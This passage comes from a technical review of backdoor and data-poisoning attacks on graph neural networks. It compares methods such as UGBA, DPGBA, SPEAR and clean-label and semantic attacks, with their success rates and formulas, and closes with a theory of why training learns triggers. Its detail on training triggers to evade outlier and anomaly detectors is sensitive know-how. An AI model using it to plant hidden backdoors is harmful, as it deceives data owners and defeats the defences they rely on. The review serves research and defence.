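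An ablation by Dai and colleagues gives better evidence on selection than the comparison with GBAST. They replaced UGBA's sample selection with random selection, kept its trigger generator, and retuned the settings. On both Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, the full attack had a higher ASR than the random version, and its results varied much less between runs. They plot these results without giving exact numbers. The lower variation is useful in itself because a real attacker poisons the data only once.

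Choosing nodes this way takes little extra computation. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues report total training times of 41.8 seconds for UGBA and 37.7 seconds for GTA. However, the attacker needs to see the whole training graph and its labels, and a contributor who supplies only part of the data could not.

UGBA chooses which samples to poison before it trains the triggers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, instead revise the choice of poisoned graphs according to "forgetting events". A forgetting event occurs when a model misclassifies a training sample that it classified correctly earlier in training. The method aims to find the poisoned samples with the most effect, so that the attacker needs fewer of them for a given ASR. Wang and colleagues tested it on four datasets of molecules and proteins.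 Counting forgetting events requires tracking a model during training, so an attacker who can only supply data would have to count them on a surrogate model.

### Why a false label can give the attack away

Apart from its trigger, a relabelled sample still looks like a member of its original class, so a person or a program that searches for outliers may notice the mismatch. Because people find graphs harder to judge by eye than images, *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Xu and Picek, 2022) describes how a defender could automate the search. GNNExplainer, an existing tool, finds the parts of a graph that matter most to a model's prediction. The defender would use it to collect the characteristic subgraphs of each class, and then flag any graph that lacks those of its labelled class. Xu and Picek leave testing this filter to future work.

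Not every backdoor attack has to alter both the training samples and their labels. The main variants differ as follows:

| Type of attack | Changes training graphs or features | Changes training labels | Changes the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean-label | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clean-graph | No | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic | No | Yes | Only if it lacks the trigger |

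### Clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts triggers only into samples that already belong to the target class. This leaves no false labels to find, but it also makes the trigger harder to learn. In a standard attack, the rest of a poisoned sample is evidence for its original class, so the trigger is the most useful clue to the assigned label. In a clean-label attack, the rest of the sample supports the label too. If the model can already use it to assign the target class a high probability, the loss is small, and learning the trigger can reduce it very little.

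In early work on images, this competition defeated the attack. According to Xu and Picek, researchers who introduced clean-label attacks on image classifiers in 2018 found that simply adding triggers to images of the target class did not work. Xu and Picek tried the same approach on graph classification, and it worked. They used the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues and a poisoning rate of 10%, twice the rate in the Twitter experiment. They tested a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) on two molecule datasets, MUTAG and NCI1.

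| Dataset | Model | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GCN | 87.8% | 0.2 points |
| MUTAG | GIN | 84.9% | 2.2 points |
| NCI1 | GCN | 98.5% | 0.9 points |
| NCI1 | GIN | 97.6% | 1.0 points |

Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN recognises a class by several characteristic subgraphs and learns the trigger as one more, even when the others are enough. The trigger was also very conspicuous. An average NCI1 molecule has about 30 atoms and 32 bonds. A trigger with 20% of the average number of nodes has six nodes and, at a density of 0.8, about 12 links, more than a third as many as the whole molecule. Real molecules rarely contain anything so dense.

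The same property makes the results harder to interpret, because a clean model might also misclassify a molecule after such a large change. Xu and Picek do not report how often this happens, so part of the ASR on molecules could be due to evasion rather than the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did run this check on the Twitter data and found that the trigger alone had little effect.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, extended the approach to node classification with an attack called CGBA. Its trigger is a fixed set of feature values, which the attacker writes over some of a node's own features. To weaken the competing evidence, CGBA poisons the members of the target class that a surrogate model finds hardest to recognise. The score is

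$$\mathrm{Score}(v_i)=-\big(m_i+\beta\,\deg(v_i)\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the surrogate's confidence that the node belongs to the target class and $\beta$ is 0.01. Because of the minus sign, taking the highest scores does select nodes with low confidence and few links. Ten extra links count as much as 0.1 of confidence. The benefit is clear from the loss, which is 0.69 for a node with a confidence of 0.5 and only 0.05 for one with a confidence of 0.95. The uncertain node leaves training much more to gain from the trigger.

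Xia and colleagues changed 5% of the features of each poisoned node and tested four kinds of GNN on three citation networks. For comparison, they adapted Xu and Picek's simple method by writing random values into the features of randomly chosen nodes. Both methods poisoned the same number of nodes and altered the same number of features. In the table, the node counts are calculated from the stated rates and a training set of 70% of the nodes, and each range covers the four models.

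| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned nodes | ASR of simple method | ASR of CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2% | about 38 | 62–83% | 94–100% |
| Citeseer | 2% | about 47 | 41–74% | 97–100% |
| Pubmed | 1% | about 138 | 47–63% | 97–100% |

CGBA changed clean accuracy by less than half a point in most cases. On Pubmed, poisoning about 69 nodes, half the usual number, still gave an ASR of 96.9%. In an ablation that poisoned a third of the usual number, choosing uncertain nodes worked much better than choosing random ones on all three datasets.

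The simple method did much worse here than in Xu and Picek's experiments, which fits the idea that the trigger has to compete with genuine evidence. CGBA's success may not come from the backdoor alone. The attacker optimises the trigger to raise the target-class confidence of a surrogate model trained on clean data, and such a trigger could also push test nodes into the target class in an unpoisoned model. Xia and colleagues report only clean accuracy for clean models, so the contribution of the poisoning is unknown.

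Yang, Tang and colleagues tested clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA, with a single trigger node for each poisoned node. They designed these versions to evade their own defence, but they also measured them without it. The results on Cora were very different for the two attacks:

| Poisoned nodes | ASR of UGBA version | ASR of DPGBA version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.2% | 53.7% |
| 20 | 90.3% | 70.9% |
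| 40 | 93.7% | 67.0% |
| 80 | 93.0% | 61.6% |
| 160 | 93.1% | 81.2% |

The UGBA version had almost as high an ASR as UGBA with three-node triggers and false labels, which reached 94.1% with the same 10 nodes. DPGBA's ASR fell much further, from 92.4% to 53.7%. In another experiment, DPGBA with a single trigger node and false labels had an ASR of 74.8%, so the smaller trigger accounts for about 18 points of the loss and the correct labels for about 21. A version that combined the two attacks did worst, with an ASR of 21.6% for 10 nodes and 49.0% for 160.

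Correct labels do help the attacker by damaging the model less. With 160 poisoned nodes, clean accuracy was 82.5% with the clean-label version of DPGBA and 78.1% with the standard one, although the smaller trigger may explain some of the difference.

The attacker can also run out of suitable samples. Cora's seven classes have between 180 and 818 nodes. Poisoning 160 nodes from one class would take about a fifth of the largest class or almost nine tenths of the smallest.

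### Changing only the labels

Some attackers can change labels but not the data. Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, consider a company that hires outside workers, one of whom is the attacker, to label its data. The attacker cannot insert a trigger into the training graph, so the trigger must be something that some nodes already have.

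Dai and Sun use a combination of features that is typical of the target class. For each feature, the attacker calculates the average value among training nodes of the target class and subtracts the average among all $N$ training nodes:

$$x_s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y_t}x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of training nodes in the target class. If a feature has the value 1 in 40% of the target class and in 10% of all nodes, and 0 elsewhere, its result is 0.3. The features with the highest results form the trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger is 5% of the features, or about 72 of the 1,433 in Cora.

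The attacker then finds nodes outside the target class with high values for these features and relabels those with the highest totals as the target class. The false labels turn these nodes from evidence against a link between the features and the target class into evidence for it. To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets the chosen features of a test node to the highest value in the graph. The attack leaves the training graph clean but requires control over the test node's features.

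Dai and Sun relabelled 5% of the training nodes in four citation networks and compared the method with a version that uses randomly chosen features.

| Dataset | Relabelled nodes | ASR, chosen features | ASR, random features | Loss of clean accuracy, chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | about 27 | 99.8% | 93.6% | 2.4 points |
| CiteSeer | about 33 | 96.8% | 53.3% | –1.9 points |
| Cora_ML | about 28 | 91.3% | 28.8% | 0.2 points |
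| PubMed | about 197 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 1.4 points |

Because the chosen features are typical of the target class, raising them to the maximum might deceive a clean model too. Dai and Sun did not test this, but their results at lower poisoning rates give some indication. On Cora_ML, the ASR rose from 37.8% at a rate of 1% to 91.3% at 5%. The trigger is the same at both rates, so most of the effect must come from the false labels. On CiteSeer, the ASR was already 82.3% at 1%, with only about seven nodes relabelled, so the features may account for much more of the result.

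Dai and Sun argue that false labels are a good disguise because ordinary datasets contain many labelling errors. This contradicts the reasoning behind clean-label attacks, and Dai and Sun's own figures give grounds for doubt. The target is the smallest class in all four datasets. In Cora, about 36 training nodes would belong to it, so 27 false labels would make up more than 40% of the nodes labelled as that class after poisoning. An error rate of 5% across a dataset may look ordinary, but anyone who checked a sample of the target class would probably notice the false labels.

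### Triggers that are already in the data

*A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Dai, Xiong and Cao, 2023) also changes only labels, but its trigger is a type of node that occurs naturally, such as a particular chemical element. The attack is called semantic because the trigger has a meaning in the data. A molecule that already contains the element can activate the backdoor without any change.

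The AIDS dataset, for example, has 2,000 molecules with 38 types of node. The target class has 400 molecules and the other class has 1,600. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attacker may relabel 40 molecules. To be able to relabel nearly all the molecules outside the target class that contain a chosen type of node, the attacker looks for a type that occurs in about 40 of them. The closest is type 7, which occurs in 49 molecules outside the target class and 42 in it.

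To choose which 40 of the 49 molecules to relabel, the attacker trains a separate model on the clean data, sets the features of the type 7 nodes to zero, and measures how much the model's confidence in the original label changes. The attacker then gives the target label to the 40 molecules with the largest changes. This raises the number of molecules with type 7 nodes that have the target label from 42 of 91 (46%) to 82 of 91 (90%), so a model trained on the poisoned data can learn that type 7 nodes indicate the target class.

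Dai, Xiong and Cao tested the backdoor on unmodified molecules and proteins that contained the trigger and did not belong to the target class.

| Dataset | ASR at 1% | ASR at 2% | ASR at 3% | ASR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 20.8% | 93.6% | 99.9% | – |
| NCI1 | 78.6% | 98.5% | 99.9% | – |
| PROTEINS | 43.9% | 66.2% | 99.9% | – |
| ENZYMES | 32.4% | 43.7% | 61.1% | 99.9% |

The number of relabelled samples may not be the only cause of this steep increase. The attacker chooses the type of node to match the poisoning rate, so a higher rate can also mean a different trigger. On ENZYMES, the highest rate also lowered clean accuracy from 40.3% to 32.9%, a large loss for a model that was already weak.

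For test graphs without the trigger, the researchers turned randomly chosen nodes into trigger nodes and left the links unchanged. Converting one node per graph gave an ASR of 98.0% on AIDS, and converting two gave 99.9% on NCI1. The other two datasets needed far more: 16 nodes per graph on PROTEINS, about 40% of the average number, for an ASR of 82.0%, and 11 on ENZYMES, about a third, for 88.0%. Changes on that scale would be difficult to make to a real protein, so the attack is most plausible on these two datasets when the input already contains the trigger.

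A natural trigger can also activate the backdoor without an attacker, and the reported clean accuracy excludes these errors. Dai, Xiong and Cao measured ASR on the test graphs that contain the trigger and belong to non-target classes, and clean accuracy on the rest. For AIDS at a rate of 3%, the excluded group would be about 12 of the 400 test molecules. Counting them as errors would lower the backdoored model's accuracy from 98.2% to about 95%, compared with 98.8% for the clean model. A victim with independently labelled test data could notice that loss. If the attacker had also labelled the test data, these molecules could carry the target label, and the model's errors would be counted as correct.

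## What does the trigger look like, and where is it inserted?

The simplest trigger is a pattern of links that the attacker generates at random and puts into every poisoned graph, as Zhang and colleagues did in the Twitter experiment. Their attack, which later papers call SBA, lets the attacker choose the pattern's size and density. They decided against a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes is linked, because a defender could search for one. Larger and denser triggers work better. On Twitter, increasing the trigger from 13 nodes to 19 (from 20% to 30% of the average number of nodes per graph) raised the ASR from 82% to 90%.

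### Random patterns

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of generating the trigger pattern. The Erdős–Rényi model links each pair of nodes with a fixed probability, independently of other pairs. The small-world model starts with a ring of nodes linked to their nearest neighbours, then moves one end of some links to random nodes. Preferential attachment adds nodes one at a time and tends to link each new node to those that already have many links. The last two models imitate real networks, which often have short paths between nodes and a few highly connected hubs.

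The comparison used a density of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.8, because preferential attachment can't produce dense patterns. Preferential attachment starts with $k$ unlinked nodes and gives every later node $k$ links, so a 13-node trigger has $k(13-k)$ links. That is at most 42 of the 78 possible links, or 54%.

The Erdős–Rényi triggers, the least natural of the three, had the highest ASR. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other two kinds are harder for the model to associate with the target class because they resemble parts of the clean graphs. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the small-world triggers poorly. They made those triggers by moving each link in a ring with a probability of 0.8, which produces something close to a random graph.

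In another experiment, which gives better evidence, they deleted links at random from the Twitter graphs to get average densities between 0.1 and 0.5, and used triggers with a density of 0.3. The ASR tended to fall as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped at 0.3, where the graphs and the trigger had the same density. At that density, replacing the links among 13 random nodes leaves about as many links as before. The node features only count links, so they hardly change on average either, and the model has little to recognise the trigger by.

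The trigger's density seems to matter more than its exact pattern. When the researchers drew a new random trigger for every poisoned graph and every test graph, the ASR was 81%, compared with 82% for a single fixed trigger. They suggest that the random triggers may be isomorphic, meaning they have the same pattern of links once the nodes are relabelled. But two independent draws of 13 nodes will hardly ever match that closely, so the model more likely learned to recognise an unusually dense patch.

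### Replacing links or attaching new nodes

SBA and GTA (Xi and colleagues' attack) change the links among nodes already in the graph. Dai and colleagues consider this impractical in many networks because the attacker does not control the existing nodes. Their attack, UGBA, attaches new nodes instead. On a social network, the attacker could create a few fake accounts and link them to the target account. Zheng and colleagues also add new nodes, because this leaves all existing features and links unchanged.

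A trigger can be a single new node. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022), the attacker activates the backdoor by linking the trigger node to the target node, and the model behaves normally without this link. A single node has no internal pattern of links, so its features have to make it recognisable. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* also uses a single node as the trigger. The attacker counts how often each feature occurs in the graph and uses the counts to choose features that set the trigger node apart from ordinary nodes.

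An attacker who replaces existing links must also choose which nodes to use. Zhang and colleagues compared random nodes with the most-linked nodes, the least-linked nodes, and a group of nodes with many links to one another.

| Dataset | Trigger size | ASR, random nodes | ASR, most links | ASR, fewest links | ASR, densely connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 13 | 82% | 68% | 55% | 28% |
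| Bitcoin | 3 | 78% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| COLLAB | 15 | 76% | 76% | 74% | 76% |

Placement made a large difference on Twitter. With densely connected nodes, the ASR was no higher than the 28% that the researchers measured for a poisoned model on test graphs without a trigger, probably because replacing one dense patch with another changes very little. However, this should also apply to COLLAB, a dataset of researchers' collaboration networks, where the graphs are almost as dense and placement hardly mattered. The COLLAB results may depend less on the backdoor, since even a clean model assigned 52% of the triggered COLLAB graphs to the target class, compared with 24% on Twitter. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They recommend random placement because its results were the most stable.

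Later papers disagree on whether to replace important or unimportant parts of a graph. According to *Krait* (2024), a paper on attacks against graph prompts, an attack called Motif-Backdoor worked better with subgraphs of low importance. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite in DPSBA, its attack on graph classification. DPSBA takes the nodes with the most links as candidates, removes each one in turn, and replaces the nodes whose removal changes a surrogate model's output the most. Omitting this step lowered the ASR only slightly, from 73.9% to 70.7% on a protein dataset and from 94.8% to 93.7% on the AIDS dataset of molecules.

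### Several triggers for several classes

Most attacks have one target class, but BadImplant lets the attacker choose among several by using a different trigger for each. The model then has to distinguish the triggers from one another as well as from clean data. It also has fewer examples of each trigger to learn from. If five triggers share a poisoning rate of 5% equally, each appears in 1% of the training graphs.

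*Krait* describes an earlier multi-target attack that sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to particular values. It handled only a few target classes, such as two or four, too few to cover every label in many datasets.

### Triggers from a generator

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA replace the fixed trigger with a generator, a small neural network that produces a different trigger for each graph or node, adapted to the graph around it. The attacker trains the generator together with a model that imitates the victim's, and later uses the generator to make the triggers that activate the backdoor.

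GTA's generator starts from the part of the graph that the trigger will replace. A graph attention network turns each node $i$ in that part into an encoding $z_i$, a list of numbers that reflects the node's features and surroundings. The generator then decides which trigger nodes to link and what features to give them:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\mathbb 1\big[\cos(W_cz_i,\,W_cz_j)\ge 0.5\big],\qquad \tilde X_i=\sigma(W_fz_i+b_f).$$

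Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, and training adjusts $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$. If $W_c$ turns the encodings of two nodes into $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, their similarity is 0.71, so the trigger links them. If $W_c$ turned the second encoding into $(1,3)$ instead, the similarity would be 0.32 and the trigger would not link them.

GTA's trigger depends on the part of the graph it replaces, but GTA chooses that part for its similarity to the trigger. Xi and colleagues deal with this circular dependence by starting from a random part and then updating the trigger and the location in turn.

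They also measured how much the adaptation helps, by comparing GTA with two fixed triggers. The first is a complete subgraph whose nodes all have the same optimised features. For the second, the attacker optimises the links and gives each node its own features, but still uses one trigger everywhere. These are the ASRs:

| Dataset | Task | Complete subgraph | Optimised fixed trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
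| WinMal (Windows programs) | Graph classification | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| AIDS | Graph classification | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Toxicant (molecules) | Graph classification | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| Bitcoin | Node classification | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% |
| Facebook | Node classification | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% |

All of these attackers also modified the model's parameters, so the figures are not comparable with those for attacks that only poison data. The gains are largest for Toxicant and the Bitcoin network. Xi and colleagues attribute the gains in node classification to the size and variety of the networks, where a trigger that suits one neighbourhood may not suit another. Their measure of success is also stricter for node classification, because it counts every unlabelled node close enough for the trigger to influence. As they increased the trigger from 3 nodes to 15, the ASR first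 rose and then fell slightly, probably because a larger trigger comes within reach of many more nodes.

UGBA's generator is simpler. It takes only the features $x_i$ of the node that will receive the trigger and passes them through an ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP):

$$h_i=\mathrm{MLP}(x_i),\qquad X_i^g=W_fh_i,\qquad A_i^g=W_ah_i.$$

$X_i^g$ holds the features of the trigger nodes and $A_i^g$ the links among them. For a three-node trigger on OGB-arxiv, where each node has 128 features, the generator produces 384 feature values and a three-by-three table of links. It rounds the table's entries to 0 or 1 when building the trigger, but uses the unrounded values to compute weight updates during training.

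To keep linked nodes similar, as UGBA requires, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the generator's loss. For a link between nodes $u$ and $w$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\;T-\mathrm{sim}(u,w)\big).$$

The loss adds up the penalties for every link inside a trigger and every link that attaches a trigger to the graph. With a threshold $T$ of 0.8, a link between nodes with a similarity of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the loss, and one between nodes with a similarity of 0.9 adds nothing. The benefit was large on OGB-arxiv, where deleting the links between the least similar nodes reduced GTA's ASR from 75.0% to 0.01%, but UGBA's only from 96.6% to 93.1%.

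High cosine similarity does not fully disguise a trigger node, because it compares only the direction of two lists of features and ignores their magnitude. If a node has the features $(1,2)$ and a trigger node has $(50,100)$, their similarity is 1, although the trigger node may be far outside the normal range. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's generator gives trigger nodes very large features, which cosine similarity does not penalize and the victim's model learns easily. When the researchers removed the 3% of Pubmed nodes that looked most unusual to an outlier detector, the ASR fell from 92.3% to zero for UGBA and from 86.6% to zero for GTA.

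Their own attack, DPGBA, has nearly the same generator as UGBA but trains it against a detector. The detector estimates the probability $q(v)$ that a node $v$ is genuine, while the generator tries to produce trigger nodes that the detector accepts:

$$\min_{\text{generator}}\;\max_{\text{detector}}\;\Big(\sum_{v\in R}\ln q(v)+\sum_{v\in B}\ln\big(1-q(v)\big)\Big).$$

$B$ is the set of trigger nodes, and $R$ is a selection of typical nodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues leave unusual nodes out of $R$ because real data contain some outliers, and if $R$ included them, a generator could get past the detector by producing trigger nodes that resemble them. To find typical nodes, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and keep the nodes whose reconstruction error is close to the average.

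Training against the detector made the triggers less effective, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues added two more objectives. One makes the surrogate model's representations of triggered nodes similar to one another and to those of nodes in the target class. The other gives more weight to nodes on which the attack is less effective. A node's weight is $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target class after the trigger is in place. A node with $p=0.1$ has a weight of 0.90, while a node with $p=0.9$ has a weight of 0.41. With these additions, DPGBA had an ASR of 92.6% on Pubmed without the outlier filter and 91.8% with it.

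A trigger that evades one defence can still fail against another. DPGBA makes its trigger nodes look ordinary but does not require them to resemble the nodes it links them to. When Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, deleted links between dissimilar nodes, DPGBA's ASR fell from 95.7% to 17.0% on Cora and from 94.7% to zero on OGB-arxiv. The same paper reports much weaker results for the outlier filter than Zhang, Lin and colleagues do. GTA kept an ASR of 85.4% on Pubmed with the filter applied.

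### Changing only features

UGBA and DPGBA both have to create links, and many defences look for suspicious links. SPEAR, an attack by Ding and colleagues, avoids this problem by leaving the graph's structure unchanged and altering a few features of existing nodes. It alters at most 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever is greater, which is about 29 features per node on Cora, ten on Pubmed and five on OGB-arxiv. The attacker can also exclude sensitive features, such as credit records in a financial network, because changing them might set off an alarm.

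With so few features to work with, the attacker wants the ones that influence predictions most. SPEAR calculates an importance score for each feature $m$ from all the labelled nodes together:

$$\phi(m)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D_a\setminus\{m\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(r(S\cup\{m\})-r(S)\big).$$

$D_a$ is the full set of $d$ features, and $r(S)$ measures how well a model predicts the labels when it has only the features in $S$. The score is the average improvement from adding feature $m$ to the features the model already has. Suppose the only features are $a$ and $b$, and $r$ is 0 with neither, 3 with $a$ alone, 1 with $b$ alone and 6 with both. Adding $a$ improves the prediction by 3 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its score is 4. The score of $b$ is 2. Hundreds of features have far too many subsets to try, so an attacker would have to approximate the score.

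SPEAR changes the same features in every poisoned node, since Ding and colleagues expect that varying them would confuse the victim's model. The amounts differ, however. A generator calculates the change for each node from the features of the node and its neighbours:

$$\tau_i=x_i+\mathcal T_t(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ summarises the neighbourhood, $\mathcal T_t$ is the generator and $\tau_i$ holds the altered features. When the researchers gave the generator no information about neighbours, the ASR fell by 22.5 points on Cora, 4.5 on Pubmed and 1.1 on OGB-arxiv.

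SPEAR also has a term in its loss that is meant to keep $\tau_i$ similar to $x_i$, but the published formula appears to have the wrong sign. For each node the term is

$$-\log\big(1+\alpha\,(1-\cos(x_i,\tau_i))\big).$$

With $\alpha=1$, the formula gives 0 when the features have not changed direction and about −0.41 when the similarity has dropped to 0.5. Training minimises the loss, so this formula would favour larger changes. Ding and colleagues' published code would show which formula they used.

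SPEAR's ASR on the three datasets was 95.0% to 98.9% without a defence and at least 88.9% under each of three defences. Every rival attack failed against at least one of those defences. SPEAR also remained highly effective on OGB-arxiv when the attacker could change only one of the 128 features.

That last result may be hard to reproduce outside a dataset. Each paper's features in OGB-arxiv are the average of the word embeddings in its title and abstract, so changing one word would alter many of the 128 numbers at once. The attacker would also have to edit the target node itself, whereas attaching new nodes may only require a link to it.

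The values matter as well as the choice of features. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) builds its trigger from the highest feature values found among nodes of the target class. In a comparison on Pubmed, the highest values worked better than random ones, and the lowest worked worst. Extreme values were also an advantage for UGBA's generator.

### What the domain allows

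A generator can produce a graph that couldn't occur in real data. For example, a feature that records whether an article contains a certain keyword must be 0 or 1. Dong and colleagues show how their attack keeps to these values, using an example article with ten such features. GNNExplainer picks out the three that matter most to the model's prediction. The attacker first sets all three to their average value, 0.67, then uses a search to move them to allowed values, in this case 1 for all three. Finally, the attacker removes some of the article's links based on how similar the linked nodes are.

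Software has stricter requirements, because a malicious program is useless to its author if it no longer runs. Xi and colleagues tested this with 211 Android apps, some of them malicious. A GNN classified each app from its call graph, in which the nodes are methods and the links are calls between them. The attacker could add calls that don't change what the app does, but could not remove existing ones. In one version of the test, the attacker could also increase the counts of 15 kinds of instruction by adding more of them.

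| What the attacker could change | ASR with these limits | ASR without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| Calls and features | 96.2% | 100% |

The limits weakened the attack very little, although the sample was small. If the tests used the half of the dataset that the researchers set aside for this task, about 106 apps, the differences amount to three and four apps. The researchers installed the modified apps, ran the methods containing the added calls, and found no crashes or errors. They acknowledge that a defender who decompiled an app might identify the useless calls and remove them.

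Hardware designs have a similar constraint. PoisonedGNN, a 2023 attack by Alrahis and colleagues on GNNs that check hardware designs, has to add its trigger without changing the function the circuit computes. A random pattern of connections like SBA's would usually break the circuit.

In other domains, it may be impossible to turn the altered graph back into a real input. Xi and colleagues cite fingerprints, which are hard to modify, and molecules, where it is hard to tell whether a compound with the altered structure can exist. This affects much of the published evidence, since attacks on graph classification are commonly tested on fingerprints and molecules.

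### Easy to learn, easy to find

Wang, Sun and colleagues measured how a trigger's rarity affects its success and visibility. They compared the least common and most common motifs in the AIDS dataset, where a motif is a small pattern of links such as a triangle or a square. To measure visibility, they trained an anomaly detector on clean graphs and calculated its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered graph as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

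The table also includes two versions of DPSBA. The first, like DPGBA, trains its trigger generator against detectors, one for links and one for features. The second trains the generator without the detectors.

| Trigger | ASR | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Least common motif | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Most common motif | 56.1% | 89.4% |
| DPSBA | 94.8% | 72.7% |
| DPSBA without training against detectors | 99.5% | 93.7% |

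The rare motif was much more effective, but the detector could separate it from clean data almost perfectly. The gap in effectiveness was even greater when the poisoned graphs kept their correct labels. The rare motif still had an ASR of 84.4%, while the common one's fell to 1.8%, because a pattern already present in many clean graphs of every class is a weak predictor of the label.

DPSBA had a higher ASR than either motif and was harder to detect, so an attacker can improve both by designing the trigger better. Within DPSBA, however, a higher ASR still came with easier detection. Removing the training against detectors raised the ASR by about 5 points on AIDS and 17 on the protein dataset, but it also raised the AUC by 21 and 30 points. Giving that training more weight lowered both. Both the ASR and the AUC also rose as Wang, Sun and colleagues enlarged the trigger from three nodes to six.

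## Why does ordinary training learn the trigger?

Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, and learning the trigger reduces the loss on the poisoned samples. If clean samples never contain the trigger, learning it doesn't increase the loss on them. A small linear example, much simpler than any working GNN, shows how this works.

### One trigger node and one unused feature

Suppose a classifier averages each feature over a node and its $d$ neighbours, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means the target class. A clean node from the other class has the score $-m$, where $m$ is its margin, the distance of its score from zero.

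The attacker links one trigger node to it. The trigger node has a single non-zero feature, with the value $a$, which no clean node uses. If $w$ is the weight on that feature, the new score is

$$s=\frac{-m(d+1)+wa}{d+2}.$$

The original $d+1$ nodes still contribute $-m(d+1)$ in total, but the average now covers $d+2$ nodes. The prediction flips when

$$wa>m(d+1).$$

$wa$ must exceed $5m$ for a node with 4 neighbours and $100m$ for a node with 99, because averaging over more nodes dilutes the trigger more.

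Training determines whether $w$ gets that large. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the target class for a poisoned node. With cross-entropy loss averaged over the training set, and poisoned nodes that all have $d$ neighbours, one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,\gamma\,(1-p)\,\frac{a}{d+2}.$$

The feature is zero for clean nodes, so they contribute nothing to this change, and $w$ has no effect on their predictions, however large it becomes. The change is proportional to the poisoning rate $\gamma$, so $w$ needs five times as many steps at a rate of 1% as at 5%.

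Many training procedures also use weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the weight stops growing when the penalty balances the pull of the poisoned nodes. It gets past the flipping point only if

$$\gamma>\frac{2\lambda m(d+1)(d+2)}{a^2}.$$

In the table, $m=1$, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, $w$ starts at zero, and the other weights stay fixed. The step counts are for training without the penalty.

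| Neighbours | Trigger value $a$ | Weight needed | Steps at $\gamma=5\%$ | Lowest $\gamma$ with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | about 10 | 0.03% |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | about 330,000 | impossible |
| 99 | 10 | 10 | about 3,300 | 10.1% |

A larger trigger value $a$ helps the attacker because the weight both grows faster and has less far to grow. Making $a$ ten times larger therefore cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 100. This is consistent with the very large features that UGBA's generator gives its trigger nodes.

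The attacker can also attach more trigger nodes. With $k$ of them, the condition becomes $kwa>m(d+1)$. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues found that a second trigger node raised UGBA's ASR from 83.0% to 98.9%, but a third, fourth or fifth brought no further gain.

Correct labels slow the attack because the factor $1-p$ starts smaller. For a node with four neighbours and a margin of 3, $1-p$ starts at 0.92 if the node comes from another class and has a false label, but at 0.08 if it belongs to the target class. With the correct label, the trigger's weight therefore grows about twelve times more slowly at first. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* tested four attacks with correct labels on Pubmed. Their ASRs were between 22% and 71% with 100 poisoned nodes, and using 300 raised none of them by as much as one point. As in the example, the model may already fit the poisoned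 nodes well, so adding more has little effect.

### A more general result

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a general version of the example for data without a graph. It considers linear classifiers and clean data that leave at least one direction in feature space unused, where a direction can be a single feature or a combination of several. If the attacker shifts samples by a fixed amount in an unused direction and gives them the target label, a learner that minimises its training errors will, with high probability, learn both the original task and the backdoor.

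The number of poisoned samples needed does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned samples can be a vanishingly small share of a large training set. In the example, however, weight decay sets a minimum for that share. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger moves each input by no more than the clean data's margin, and the weights may be no larger than the clean data require, the learner cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set without errors.

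They also define memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while keeping its predictions on real data. A backdoor exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results and adds that a capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

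The proofs assume that there are two classes, that the model can classify the clean data perfectly, and that samples are drawn independently. Nodes in a graph are not independent, because they share neighbours.

### How a trigger moves a node's representation

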